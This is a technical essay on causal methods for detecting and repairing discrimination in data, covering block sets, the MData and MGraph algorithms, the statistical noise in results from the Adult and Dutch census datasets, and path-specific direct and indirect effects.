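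Bonchi and colleagues prove that the network converges to the correct one as the number of records grows, but only under strong conditions. The analyst's order must be correct and complete, any errors in the data must be uniformly random, and an effect with several causes must occur only when all of them are present. Lending rarely meets the last condition, since a bank may refuse someone for either a low income or a bad credit history. The condition may better suit models of how cancers develop, which are the method's other use and the subject of Ramazzotti's *A Model of Selective Advantage for the Efficient Inference of Cancer Clonal Evolution* (2016). When the condition doesn't hold, Bonchi and colleagues claim only that the network will contain the true causal arrows where the cause raises the probability of the effect.

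The 2017 version adds an algorithm that also searches for the causal order. On Adult, it produced the same five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring groups, and the score for women changed from 0.98 to 0.94. This shows that the scores are fairly stable, but not that the algorithm found the right order, because different orders can fit the same data equally well.

Pearl argues against theories like Suppes's that a cause should change the probability of its effect when someone intervenes, not merely be associated with a higher probability. Bonchi and colleagues reply that this objection is largely irrelevant here, because nobody can run an experiment that changes people's race or sex. But Pearl's approach doesn't always require an experiment, since an analyst with a correct causal graph that includes the relevant common causes can calculate many effects of an intervention from existing records.

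Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) make two objections to the random-walk method in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. The first is that the network is impractical when there are many attribute values. This seems too strong, since Bonchi and colleagues built one with 386 nodes on a laptop in a few minutes. The second is that nobody knows how the number of walks relates to a difference in decision rates. This is a serious problem, because in the invented bank example a group with a higher approval rate received a discrimination score of 0.75. On their own version of Adult, Zhang and colleagues put the direct effect of sex at 2.5 percentage points and the effect through marital status at 17.5. The random-walk score of 0.98 for women cannot be converted into either figure.

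## An invented university: which partitions can show direct discrimination

Random-walk scores can't be converted into a difference in admission rates. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, Zhang and colleagues instead measure discrimination as a risk difference and use the causal graph only to decide which cells to measure it in. They illustrate this with two invented sets of applicants to a university that offers two majors, computer science and electrical engineering. Each record gives the applicant's sex, major, test score (low or high) and admission decision.

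### A gap that comes from the choice of major

| First table | Women admitted | Men admitted | Risk difference (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low score | 90 of 450 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0 |
| Computer science, high score | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Electrical engineering, low score | 60 of 150 (40%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 0 |
| Electrical engineering, high score | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0 |
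| All low scores | 150 of 600 (25%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | +10 points |
| All high scores | 220 of 400 (55%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | +10 |
| All computer science | 240 of 750 (32%) | 80 of 250 (32%) | 0 |
| All electrical engineering | 130 of 250 (52%) | 390 of 750 (52%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | +10 |

The paper prints 46% as the men's overall rate, but its own counts give 47%.

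An analyst who groups applicants by test score alone finds that women's admission rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's at both score levels. Dividing the applicants by both major and test score removes the gap. It arises because, at each score level, 75% of the men but only 25% of the women applied to electrical engineering, where the admission rate is 20 points higher than in computer science. Multiplying the 50-point difference in applications by the 20-point difference in admission rates gives the 10-point gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a lawsuit based on the overall gap, or on the gaps by test score, would be groundless.

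They say that test score alone is intuitively the wrong attribute to divide by because it is uncorrelated with sex, and Zhang and Wu (2017) give the same reason in *Anti-discrimination learning*. But the lack of correlation can't be what makes the partition misleading, because test score is also uncorrelated with sex in the second table, where leaving it out hides every gap.

### Gaps that cancel out

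| Second table | Women admitted | Men admitted | Risk difference (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low score | 135 of 450 (30%) | 54 of 150 (36%) | +6 points |
| Computer science, high score | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −10 |
| Electrical engineering, low score | 240 of 600 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | +5 |
| Electrical engineering, high score | 180 of 300 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −10 |
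| All computer science | 285 of 750 (38.0%) | 94 of 250 (37.6%) | −0.4 |
| All electrical engineering | 420 of 900 (46.7%) | 140 of 300 (46.7%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 705 of 1,650 (42.7%) | 234 of 550 (42.5%) | −0.2 |

Here the university looks fair overall and within each major. Only the finer partition shows that it favours men among applicants with low scores and women among those with high scores. Zhang and colleagues call the low-score gaps clear evidence of discrimination against women. They suggest that the high-score gaps could be reverse discrimination, or tokenism, in which the university turns down some strong male applicants so that it can deny discriminating against women.

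With a threshold of 5 points, all four cells count as discriminatory. The gap for electrical engineering applicants with low scores is exactly 5 points, and a gap must be strictly below the threshold to pass. In a real sample this would be weak evidence, because no single gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The example treats the records as the whole population, and Zhang and colleagues offer a looser criterion for samples.

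### Block sets

The causal graph that Zhang and colleagues use for both tables has four arrows. Sex points to major and to admission, and major and test score each point to admission. To find out which partitions can measure direct discrimination, they delete the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision and leave the rest of the graph alone. A block set is then any set of attributes that meets two conditions:

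1. It d-separates the protected attribute from the decision in the altered graph.
2. It contains nothing that the decision causes, directly or through other attributes.

As in the loan example, a gap inside a cell must then come from the deleted arrow.

In the altered graph, the only remaining path from sex to admission runs through major. Holding major fixed blocks it, so the block sets are major alone and major with test score. Test score alone is not a block set because it leaves the path through major open, and the 10-point gaps in the first table came from that path.

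The second condition rules out attributes such as whether the applicant later enrolled. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same major and score apply, the university admits 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and half of those admitted enrol. Everyone who enrolled had been admitted, so that cell has no gap in admission rates. Among the rest, the university had admitted 30 of 70 men and 20 of 80 women, a gap of 18 points. Neither cell shows the true gap of 20 points, even though enrolment does not violate the first condition.

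Zhang and colleagues state in one theorem that a partition is meaningful, that is, its gaps measure direct discrimination, if and only if a block set forms it. In a second theorem, they state that a dataset is free of direct discrimination if and only if the gap is below the threshold in every cell of every block set. The first table passes this test. The second fails it, because it passes for major alone but not for major and test score together.

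*Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling* (Chen and Pearl, 2015) had already described the same two conditions as the "single-door criterion", which researchers use to decide what to control for when they estimate the strength of one arrow by regression. In a linear model each arrow has a single strength, so every set of variables that meets the conditions, whether major alone or major and test score, gives the same answer, apart from sampling error.

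The choice matters outside linear models, because a direct effect can vary with the values of the other attributes. *Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (Assaad, 2024) repeats Pearl's example of a pill that probably has a different direct effect on thrombosis in pregnant women than in other women. At the invented university, being a man has a direct effect of +6 points for one kind of applicant and −10 for another. Because direct effects can vary in this way, Zhang and colleagues require every block set to pass.

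Chen and Pearl also allow an exception that the first theorem lacks. In rare cases, a set that fails the conditions still gives the right answer by numerical coincidence. The second table is one of those cases. It contains exactly three women for every man in all four cells, so sex is unrelated to major and the path through major carries no association. Dividing by test score alone gives gaps of +5.4 points for low scores and −10 for high scores. These are accurate averages of the direct effects, although test score alone is not a block set. Dividing by major alone, which is a block set, shows almost no gap.

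### Why one partition is enough

Ten attributes besides sex and the decision can form 1,024 sets, and each additional attribute doubles that number. Zhang and colleagues prove that the analyst needs to check only one of them. This set, which they call Q, contains all the decision's direct causes except the protected attribute. At the invented university, Q contains major and test score.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the gap in any cell of any block set is a weighted average of gaps in Q. Take the computer science applicants as the cell:

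1. Divide the cell by whichever direct causes the block set leaves out, in this case test score. The men's admission rate in the whole cell is the average of their rates in the smaller cells, weighted by the share of the men in each. The women's rate is the same kind of average, with the women's shares as weights.
2. Each smaller cell has the same admission rates as the matching cell of Q. A block set may include attributes outside Q, but the decision does not cause them. By the Markov condition, they make no difference to the decision once all its direct causes are fixed.
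3. The weights for men and women are equal. If sex were still associated with test score among computer science applicants, that association could travel on along the arrow from test score to admission. The block set would have left a path open, which its definition forbids.
4. Since the weights are equal, subtracting the women's rate from the men's leaves a weighted average of the gaps in the smaller cells.

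As a formula, with b for a cell of the block set and q′ for the values of the direct causes that the block set leaves out:

gap in b = Σ P(q′ | b) × gap in the matching cell of Q

The second part shows that Q is itself a block set. Apart from the direct arrow, every path from sex to admission ends with an arrow either into or out of admission. If the arrow points into admission, it comes from a direct cause of admission. That cause is in Q and isn't a collider on the path, so holding it fixed blocks the path.

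If the last arrow instead points out of admission, the path must contain a collider, where two arrows meet. Otherwise the arrows would all lead from admission back to sex, and because sex causes admission, they would form a cycle, which a causal graph can't have. The collider nearest admission is a consequence of admission, and so is everything that collider influences. Q contains only causes of admission, and nothing that admission causes can also be a cause of it. Q therefore contains no consequences of admission, including the collider and everything it influences, so the path stays blocked.

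An average can't be further from zero than the most extreme number in it, so if every gap in Q is smaller than 5 points, every gap in every other block set is too. If any gap in Q reaches 5 points, the dataset fails, because Q is one of the block sets that have to pass.

In the second table, 60% of the computer science applicants have low scores, as do two-thirds of the electrical engineering applicants. The averages are:

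- computer science: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−10) = −0.4 points
- electrical engineering: 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−10) = 0 points

A coarser block set can therefore hide gaps but can't create them. If a major had a 7-point gap, some cell of Q would have a gap of at least 7 points, but a major with no gap could still contain cells that have one. At Berkeley, even if the three arrows in the graph are correct, the small differences within departments could be averages of larger, opposite differences among applicants with different grades.

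*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out a practical advantage of this approach. The gaps in Q can be calculated from the recorded admission rates alone, provided that the graph is right. Some other measures of direct discrimination depend on nested counterfactuals that nobody can observe, such as whether a woman would have been admitted if she had been a man but had still chosen the major she chose as a woman.

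### Which steps need the true graph

Step 1 of the proof is arithmetic and holds for any dataset, but steps 2 and 3 and the argument that Q is a block set depend on the graph.

Some mistakes in the graph do little harm. In the second table, 40% of computer science applicants have high scores, compared with 33% of electrical engineering applicants. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 800 times, yet the graph has no link between major and test score. If people with high scores tend to choose computer science, the graph should have an arrow from test score to major. Major is then a collider on the path sex → major ← test score → admission, and dividing by major alone opens that path. Major alone is therefore no longer a block set, but major and test score together still are. Any set that contains all the decision's direct causes and none of its consequences is a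 block set, whatever the other arrows are. An analyst who is unsure whether something is a direct cause can therefore include it, though this makes the cells smaller and the gaps noisier.

An unrecorded attribute that affects both major and admission, like state of residence in Kruskal's example, is a much bigger problem. Holding major fixed opens a path through the hidden attribute, but leaving major out keeps the path through major open. DAGitty's interactive tutorial *The Single-Door Criterion* shows that no set of recorded attributes blocks both paths in this pattern. The university would then have no block sets, and the identical admission rates in the first table could conceal discrimination against women in every cell.

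The method fails when the decision shares a hidden cause with an attribute influenced by sex. This describes many plausible cases, such as family wealth in lending or earlier schooling in admissions. Other hidden common causes can leave the method usable. If something unrecorded affects only test score and admission, both original block sets still work, because sex doesn't influence test scores and so no new path starts from it. If it affects only major and test score, the set containing both still works. The claim in the 2020 survey that hidden common causes make the protected attribute and the decision always dependent in the altered graph, and so prevent the method from working, is therefore too broad.

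Even when researchers assign the treatment at random, controlling for mediators is generally not a valid test for a direct effect if something unobserved affects both a mediator and the outcome, as Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) explain in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*. They propose using it as a joint test of two assumptions, that there is no direct effect and that there is no such hidden cause. If treatment and outcome are still associated once the mediators are fixed, at least one assumption is false, but the test doesn't show which. They found such an association in both of the randomised trials they re-examined, one of therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and one of information about social norms in Saudi Arabia.

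A gap in a cell of Q could also come from either discrimination or a hidden cause. Huber and colleagues would count the absence of a gap as support for both assumptions, but only because they also assume faithfulness. The exact cancellation in Kruskal's example violates faithfulness.

Cancellation is also a problem in the second table, where the PC algorithm would find sex and admission independent overall and delete the line between them. Zhang and colleagues take a missing arrow to mean that there is no direct effect, so an analyst who accepted the learned graph would conclude that the university does not discriminate directly. The analyst would find the four gaps only by checking the cells of Q despite that conclusion.

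### What "meaningful" leaves out

Even with a correct graph, the result depends on which attributes the university recorded. Chen and Pearl note that a direct effect is relative to the variables in the model, because the direct arrow stands for every route the model doesn't show separately.

If the university in the first table had not recorded major, the route through major would become part of the direct arrow. The 10-point gaps by test score would then count as direct discrimination, even though the university treats men and women with the same major and score identically. If the university in the second table had not recorded test scores, Q would contain only major and the university would pass. Neither case involves a hidden common cause, so the theorems still apply, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same admissions depending on which variables were recorded.

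The method also covers only direct discrimination, as Zhang and colleagues say at the start of their paper. In the first table, the whole 10-point gap between men and women runs through major, so the criterion does not count it. Nor would it count redlining by postcode or a diploma requirement like the one in *Griggs*. The theorems do not support calling such a dataset non-discriminatory. Measuring the influence that passes through major or postcode requires path-specific effects.

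Some deliberate discrimination can also go undetected. Suppose an admissions committee marks down anyone who attended a women's college. The college attended is then a direct cause of the decision and belongs in Q, so those applicants fall into cells that contain no men. The risk difference in those cells is undefined because there is no men's rate to compare with theirs.

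## The Dutch census and US census income records: testing and changing a dataset cell by cell

The invented university had only four cells, and its records counted as the whole population. In the same 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues applied their test to two real datasets. The first is from the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the decision. The second is Adult, the US income dataset that Bonchi and colleagues scored with random walks. In both, sex is the protected attribute and the threshold is 5 percentage points.

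### The test and the two repairs

The certification algorithm checks only Q, the decision's direct causes other than the protected attribute:

1. Find Q in the causal graph.
2. In each cell of Q, subtract the women's positive-decision rate from the men's.
3. If a gap in either direction reaches the threshold, stop and declare the dataset discriminatory.
4. If no gap does, certify the dataset as free of direct discrimination.

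If the dataset fails, the analyst can repair it with either of two algorithms, MData and MGraph. MData edits individual records. In a cell where women do worse, it picks refused women at random and makes their decisions positive:

decisions to change = women in the cell × (size of the gap − threshold), rounded up

For a cell with 1,000 women and a gap of 22.2 points, this means changing 1,000 × (0.222 − 0.05) = 172 decisions. The gap is then exactly 5 points, which still fails the test. The paper's proof does not account for this, but changing one more decision would make the cell pass.

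MData changes only women's records. Where women do better than men, it turns some of their positive decisions into rejections. In the second table for the invented university, the formula gives 35 changes, and 30 of them are rejections of women with high scores.

Local massaging starts by changing the decisions for borderline applicants, while MData changes randomly chosen decisions. Random changes within a cell create no new link between the decision and the attributes that precede it, so Q remains the right set of direct causes.

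MGraph changes probabilities first and records afterwards. Of the graph's factors, one per attribute, it alters only the decision's. It looks for the new probabilities P′ that solve this problem:

minimise Σ β × [P′(decision | sex, q) − P(decision | sex, q)]²

subject to |P′(positive | man, q) − P′(positive | woman, q)| < threshold, for every cell q

The weight β comes from the other factors and is generally larger for common combinations of attributes, so changing them adds more to the sum being minimised. This is a quadratic programming problem, meaning that it minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it efficiently. MGraph then generates a new dataset from the altered graph.

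The Euclidean distance between the old and new distributions squares each change, so it is smaller when the changes are split between the sexes. If the cell above also has 1,000 men, and we ignore all attributes outside Q, MGraph would move each sex's rate by 8.6 points, changing the decisions of 86 women and 86 men. The total is still 172 changes, but the distance is 29% smaller than with MData.

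If men are more than 5 points ahead in every cell, both repair methods by design leave them about 5 points ahead in every cell.

### What the 2016 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues learned both graphs with the PC algorithm in TETRAD, an open-source program for causal modelling, using a significance level of 0.01 for the independence tests. They sorted the attributes into three temporal tiers. The first held sex, age and country of birth, plus race in the US file (Adult). The second held education, and the third held everything else. They reduced every attribute in Adult to two values, which cut the running time from 75 minutes to under one. In the Dutch file they did this only for age.

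| | Dutch census | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 60,421 | 65,123 |
| Attributes in Q | Education and age | All nine attributes other than sex and income |
| Cells with any records | 12 | 376 of 512 |
| Range of gaps (men minus women) | +6.2 to +43.5 points | −85 to +67 points |
| Mean gap | +22.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Standard deviation | 12.5 points | 12.9 points |
| Cells above +5 points | 12 | 90 |
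| Cells below −5 points | 0 | 49 |

Both datasets fail the test. In the Dutch census, men are ahead at every combination of age and education. In Adult, the US census income dataset, most cells pass, and those that fail include some that favor men and some that favor women.

The next table compares the two repairs with random shuffling of the sex column, local massaging and local preferential sampling. Distance is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed distributions, multiplied by 1,000.

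| | Dutch records changed | Dutch distance | Adult records changed | Adult distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGraph | 8,776 | 5.09 | 676 | 1.09 |
| MData | 8,838 | 6.66 | 790 | 1.28 |
| Shuffling sex | 31,908 | 13.64 | 29,836 | 39.40 |
| Local massaging | 30,032 | 18.38 | 31,506 | 50.99 |
| Local preferential sampling | 19,998 | 14.87 | 14,962 | 35.22 |

MGraph and MData distort the data far less than the alternatives. After local massaging, 4 of the 12 Dutch cells and 97 of the 376 Adult cells still had gaps over the threshold. After local preferential sampling, 8 Dutch cells and 108 Adult cells did. Zhang and colleagues explain that these gaps remained because no single attribute is a block set in either dataset, and repairing the data for one attribute can disturb the balance for another.

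This comparison is less fair to the older methods than it looks. Kamiran and Calders, who had used both files in earlier work on preprocessing, counted 16,192 women and 32,650 men in Adult and a raw gap of 19.45 points. Removing that entire gap by massaging would take about 4,200 changes. The table lists 31,506, apparently because Zhang and colleagues ran local massaging on each attribute in turn, although its designers had intended it for only one.

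The counts of changed records may include each record twice, once as removed and once as added. All 12 Dutch gaps exceed 5 points, so raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 points should reduce MData's changes by 0.025 per woman. The published count falls by 1,276, which would require about 51,000 women in a file of 60,421 records. If each changed record is counted twice, the number of women is about 25,500, which is more believable.

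### How much of the Adult result could be chance

Small cells produce large gaps even when nobody discriminates. About 24% of people in Adult have high incomes. If that is the true rate for both sexes in a cell with 10 women and 10 men, the gap between their observed rates has a standard error of 19 percentage points and will be at least 5 points 79% of the time. With 100 of each, the gap will be that large more than 40% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about 560 of each, or about 420,000 records across 376 cells of equal size.

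The average cell in Adult has 173 records. If a third of them are women, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points a little under half the time. In the actual data, 37% of cells fail. This comparison is rough, because the cells differ in size and the gaps are less noisy where nearly everyone has a low income. In a cell of average size where only 5% have high incomes, chance would produce such a gap about 15% of the time. But even if each cell had only a 10% chance of failing, at least one of the 376 would almost certainly fail.

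The file may also contain fewer distinct records than its size suggests. The 2016 paper reports 65,123 records, but Adult has 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is exactly the size of the dataset's standard test file, so Zhang and colleagues may have included those records twice.

The most extreme gaps are consistent with very small cells. If a cell contains one woman, who has a high income, and 20 men, three of whom have high incomes, the gap is −85 points. If it contains one woman, who does not have a high income, and three men, two of whom do, the gap is +67 points.

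More cells favour men than women, 90 against 49, but random error can produce this kind of imbalance when women are scarce. Suppose a cell has three women and hundreds of men, and 10% of each sex would have high incomes in the long run. There is a 73% chance that none of the three women has a high income, which gives a gap of about 10 points in men's favour. Otherwise at least one does, and the gap is about 23 points or more in women's favour. Across many such cells, most gaps would favour men, the largest would favour women, and the mean would be close to zero. The Adult dataset shows the same pattern.

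### What a mean near zero implies

The mean of 0.4 points is informative because errors in individual cells largely average out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean gap is the same for every block set when cells are weighted by size. If their graph is right, the direct effect of sex on income in Adult is therefore close to zero on average, and almost all of the 19.45-point raw gap passes through other attributes.

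An experiment by Kamiran and Calders points to the same conclusion. They trained decision trees on both files, with and without the sex column, and measured the gap in the predictions. In Adult, the gap was 16.5 points with the column and 16.7 without it, so the other columns were enough to reproduce it. In the Dutch file, removing the column cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

The mean could be near zero because real effects cancel out, as they did at the invented university. That would require actual discrimination against women in some cells and against men in others, and we cannot distinguish this from noise using the published figures. The path-specific direct effect of 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues later found is also an average, and is below their own threshold. The claim that Adult contains direct discrimination therefore depends on individual cells, where the evidence is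 weakest.

The Dutch result is much harder to attribute to chance. The average cell has about 5,000 records, so the standard error of the gap is roughly 1.4 points if half of them are women. The mean gap is more than 17 points above the threshold. Only gaps near the minimum of 6.2 points could plausibly be below the threshold in a larger sample.

### The relaxed criterion

The looser criterion that Zhang and colleagues offer for samples allows some cells to exceed the threshold τ, provided that a gap is below τ with a probability of at least α, which the analyst chooses. They did not know how the gaps were distributed, so they used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

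P(|gap| < τ) ≥ 1 − (σ² + μ²)/τ²

Checking Q is enough here too, because no other block set has a different mean or a larger standard deviation. For Adult, with a generous threshold of 15 points, the calculation is:

1 − (0.129² + 0.004²)/0.15² = 1 − 0.7403 = 25.97%

The paper treats 25.97% as a small probability and concludes that Adult fails even the relaxed criterion. That does not follow, because 25.97% is a lower bound and the true figure could be anything from there to 100%. An analyst can use the inequality to show that a dataset meets the criterion, but not that it fails. By the paper's own count, 237 of the 376 cells (63%) have gaps within 5 points, so at least that share are within 15. At a threshold of 5 points, the formula gives a lower bound of −566%, which is uninformative. A lower bound of 95% would require a threshold of 58 points.

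The standard deviation in the formula also mixes real differences between cells with sampling noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give a formula that separates the two:

expected variance of the measured values = true variance + average sampling variance

They proposed subtracting an estimate of the last term. When they trained a model on Adult, the share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups. After their correction, they could not rule out that there was no difference.

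The gaps in the 2016 paper have a measured variance of 0.129² = 0.0166. Sampling error would account for a little over a quarter of that if the cells held 173 people each, a third of them women, and for all of it if they held about 50. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the cell sizes, so the true variance could be large or close to zero.

### Testing many cells at once

Later researchers replaced the fixed threshold with statistical tests that account for group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a standard large-sample test when the counts are large enough and a Bayesian test for small groups. They also calculated the smallest group in which a disadvantage could be detected. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people for the test to detect a disadvantage.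 When they audited a model trained on Adult, a fixed threshold of 10 points flagged a small group whose gap could have been due to chance and missed a large group with a smaller but statistically significant gap.

Another problem with testing each cell separately is that, at the 5% level, 376 tests would flag about 19 cells even if no cell had a real gap. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They searched 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for those whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. For each group, they tested the hypothesis that the excess was 5 points or less, so an observed excess of 6 points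 in a tiny group would not be enough to flag it.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, developed another test of whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. They calculate a lower confidence bound for the gap, which leads to one of three conclusions:

- If the bound is above the tolerance, the gap is a violation.
- If it is above zero but not above the tolerance, there is a gap, but it may be acceptable.
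- If it is zero, the data do not establish a gap in that direction.

For groups that do not overlap, such as the cells of Q, they combine the test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This ranks the groups from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the gap were no larger than the tolerance. It then finds the last group whose p-value is at most its rank × the permitted share of false flags ÷ the number of groups, and flags that group and every group before it.

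With 376 cells and a permitted share of 10%, a cell would need a p-value below 0.00027 to be the only one flagged. In a cell of 100 women and 100 men, that would take a gap of roughly 26 percentage points. The analyst must also name the disadvantaged group in advance, so looking for discrimination against either sex would take two tests per cell. The method's guarantees hold only for large samples, so they don't cover the smallest cells in Adult.

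A cell that is not flagged may still contain discrimination. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) presents a training method that corrects only statistically certified gaps, and acknowledges that the method does not reduce a real disparity in a small group if that disparity is not certified. The paper uses the term "fairness overfitting" for the opposite error, in which a model adjusts to sampling noise. MData may make a similar error when it changes decisions in Adult's smallest cells.

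### What census records can show

Larger cells would not settle whether the gaps are discrimination, because neither file records decisions by an identifiable decision-maker. A person's income or occupation results from their own choices and those of several employers, often over decades. The test assumes that anyone deciding about two people in the same cell should have treated them alike, but nobody compared the two people when making these choices.

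The recorded attributes are also crude. The Dutch cells match women and men on level of education and one of two age classes, but not on field of study or years of experience, so any influence those have is counted in the direct arrow from sex to occupation. In Adult, working hours are reduced to two values, so men and women in the same cell may still work quite different hours.

The graphs are also uncertain. Marital status and working hours share a tier with income, so the tiers do not determine which causes which, and other algorithms produce different graphs from these records. If a higher income makes people more likely to marry, marital status is partly a consequence of the decision and should not be in Q.

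According to Kamiran and Calders, the original Dutch file had 189,725 records, each representing a group of inhabitants. They removed minors, people with unknown professions and some middle-level professions, which left 60,420 records. Removing people with middle-level jobs can also widen the gap between men and women in the outcome. Suppose 40 of 100 men have high-level jobs, 40 middle-level and 20 low-level, while the figures for 100 women are 30, 40 and 30. The gap in high-level jobs is 10 points, but without the middle group it becomes 17 points (40 of 60 against 30 of 60). The graph also leaves out the census weights, so each record counts the same however many people it represents.

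The outcome in Adult is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, an arbitrary cut-off. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the file to a supplement of the 1994 US Current Population Survey. An income of $50,000 was then at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women, so the data contain little information about income differences among the great majority of women, who earned less. They rebuilt the file with exact incomes and moved the cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000. The gap in a trained model's predictions varied substantially with the cut-off, as did the accuracy lost by removing the gap.

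Adult was a common choice in 2016, and by 2021 more than 300 fairness papers had used it. Ding and colleagues published replacements drawn from the American Community Survey, including an income dataset with 1,664,500 records from 2018. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still included Adult as a de facto benchmark, alongside the new data.

If the new income dataset were divided into 376 cells, each would have about 4,400 records, which would remove much of the noise. The dataset would still record incomes rather than decisions. Ding and colleagues say they offer their data for comparing methods, which they distinguish from research into how much inequality there is.

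## Marital status in US income records: separating direct from indirect discrimination

The cell-by-cell test covers only direct discrimination. In their 2017 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues also measured indirect discrimination. They treated both kinds as path-specific effects, which include only the influence carried along chosen paths through the causal graph.

### The two formulas

The direct effect is the change in women's positive-decision rate if the people deciding took them for men and everything else about them stayed the same:

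direct = Σ P(positive | man, q) × P(q | woman) − P(positive | woman)

The sum runs over q, the combinations of values of the decision's other direct causes. Each term multiplies the rate for men with a given combination by the share of women who have that combination. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, interpret the legal test in *Carson* the same way.

The indirect effect is the change in women's rate if the people deciding still treated them as women, but their redlining attributes were distributed as they would be for men. It covers every path that contains at least one redlining attribute. If that includes every path except the direct arrow, the formula is:

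indirect = Σ P(positive | woman, q) × P(q | man) − P(positive | woman)

If some paths are justified, the analyst has to treat the attributes that sex directly affects separately. Those that start a redlining path get men's probabilities, and the others keep women's. In the loan example, with group B at a disadvantage, postcode as the redlining attribute and income as a justified one, this gives:

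indirect = Σ P(loan | B, postcode, income) × P(postcode | A) × P(income | B) − P(loan | B)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is discrimination if either effect is above a threshold, again 5 percentage points. They test in both directions, so they can also detect discrimination against men.

### Berkeley with department as a redlining attribute

The Berkeley table is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an analyst decides that choice of department does not justify the gap, perhaps because the university gave too few places to the fields that women chose. The analyst then needs four admission rates, two real and two hypothetical.

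| | Applying where the women applied | Applying where the men applied |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at the women's rates | 30.35% (actual women) | 51.62% |
| Admitted at the men's rates | 30.25% | 44.52% (actual men) |

If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 women would have got in instead of 557, so the direct effect is −0.1 percentage points. If women had applied to departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, 51.62% of the women would have got in. The indirect effect is 21.3 percentage points.

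These add up to 21.2 points, but the gap is only 14.2. The indirect effect is larger than the gap because it combines two advantages for women. The calculation moves many of them to department A, which was easy to get into, and keeps the women's admission rate there, which was 20 points above the men's. The men who applied to A had only the first advantage. Zhang and colleagues note in the 2019 version of their paper that the two effects need not add up to the total effect unless the causal relationships are linear.

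The direct effect also depends on whose sex changes. If the departments had treated the men as women, the men's admission rate would have risen 7.1 points, from 44.52% to 51.62%. The corresponding figure for women is close to zero because only 6% of them applied to department A, compared with 31% of the men. Under the two-way test, there was therefore direct discrimination against men at Berkeley, almost all of it in department A. Žliobaitė and colleagues' formula gave an unexplained part of −3.6 points, the midpoint between −0.1 and −7.1, because it averages the two sets of weights.

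### Results for the two census files

For Adult and the Dutch census, Zhang and colleagues chose marital status as the redlining attribute. They again learned the graphs with the PC algorithm, but moved marital status from the tier it had shared with income and occupation to the second temporal tier, with education. The new order rules out any influence of income on marital status, which is a substantial assumption.

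| | Direct effect | Indirect effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (decision: high income) | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Dutch census (decision: occupation) | 22.0 points | 0.1 points |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that Adult contains indirect but not direct discrimination against women, and that the Dutch census contains direct but not indirect discrimination against them. The Dutch result for indirect discrimination covers only the path through marital status. The graph also has a path from sex to occupation through education, and Zhang and colleagues say that its effect could be calculated but give no figure.

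Adult had failed the test for direct discrimination when they ran it cell by cell, with 139 of 376 cells over the threshold. It passes now mainly because the measure is different. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, write the direct effect in a form that shows why:

direct = Σ P(q | woman) × gap between men and women in cell q

The direct effect is an average of the gaps, weighted by the share of women in each cell, whereas the earlier test judged a dataset by its worst cell. In the second table for the invented university, every cell has a gap of at least 5 points in one direction or the other, but the direct effect is (450 × 6 − 300 × 10 + 600 × 5 − 300 × 10) ÷ 1,650 = −0.2 points, so the university would pass a test based on the direct effect.

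The average is less sensitive to chance than the figures for Adult's tiny cells, but it can miss an employer who underpays women in one occupation and overpays them in another.

Wu and colleagues adapted the method to rankings by turning each candidate's position into a score. In their example of ten job candidates, the five from the disadvantaged racial group have better education and interview results. A ranking based on those results alone puts most of that group at the top. Adding 2 points to the favoured group's scores mixes the two groups evenly, so the ranking looks fair even though the direct effect of race is 2 points for every candidate.

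### How much of the 17.5 points is an effect of sex

The formula treats the difference in marital status between men and women as an effect of sex. Zhang and colleagues reduced marital status to two values, so for it to account for 17.5 points, the share of people in one of the two categories must differ by at least 17.5 points between men and women. A gap that large is unlikely in the whole population. In 1994, when the survey behind Adult was taken, American marriages joined a man and a woman, so there were about as many wives as husbands. Widowhood and age would account for some difference, but the rest probably comes from who is in the dataset, which has two men for every woman. If wives are missing more often than husbands, much of the 17.5 points results from selection rather than from discrimination or any other effect of being a woman.

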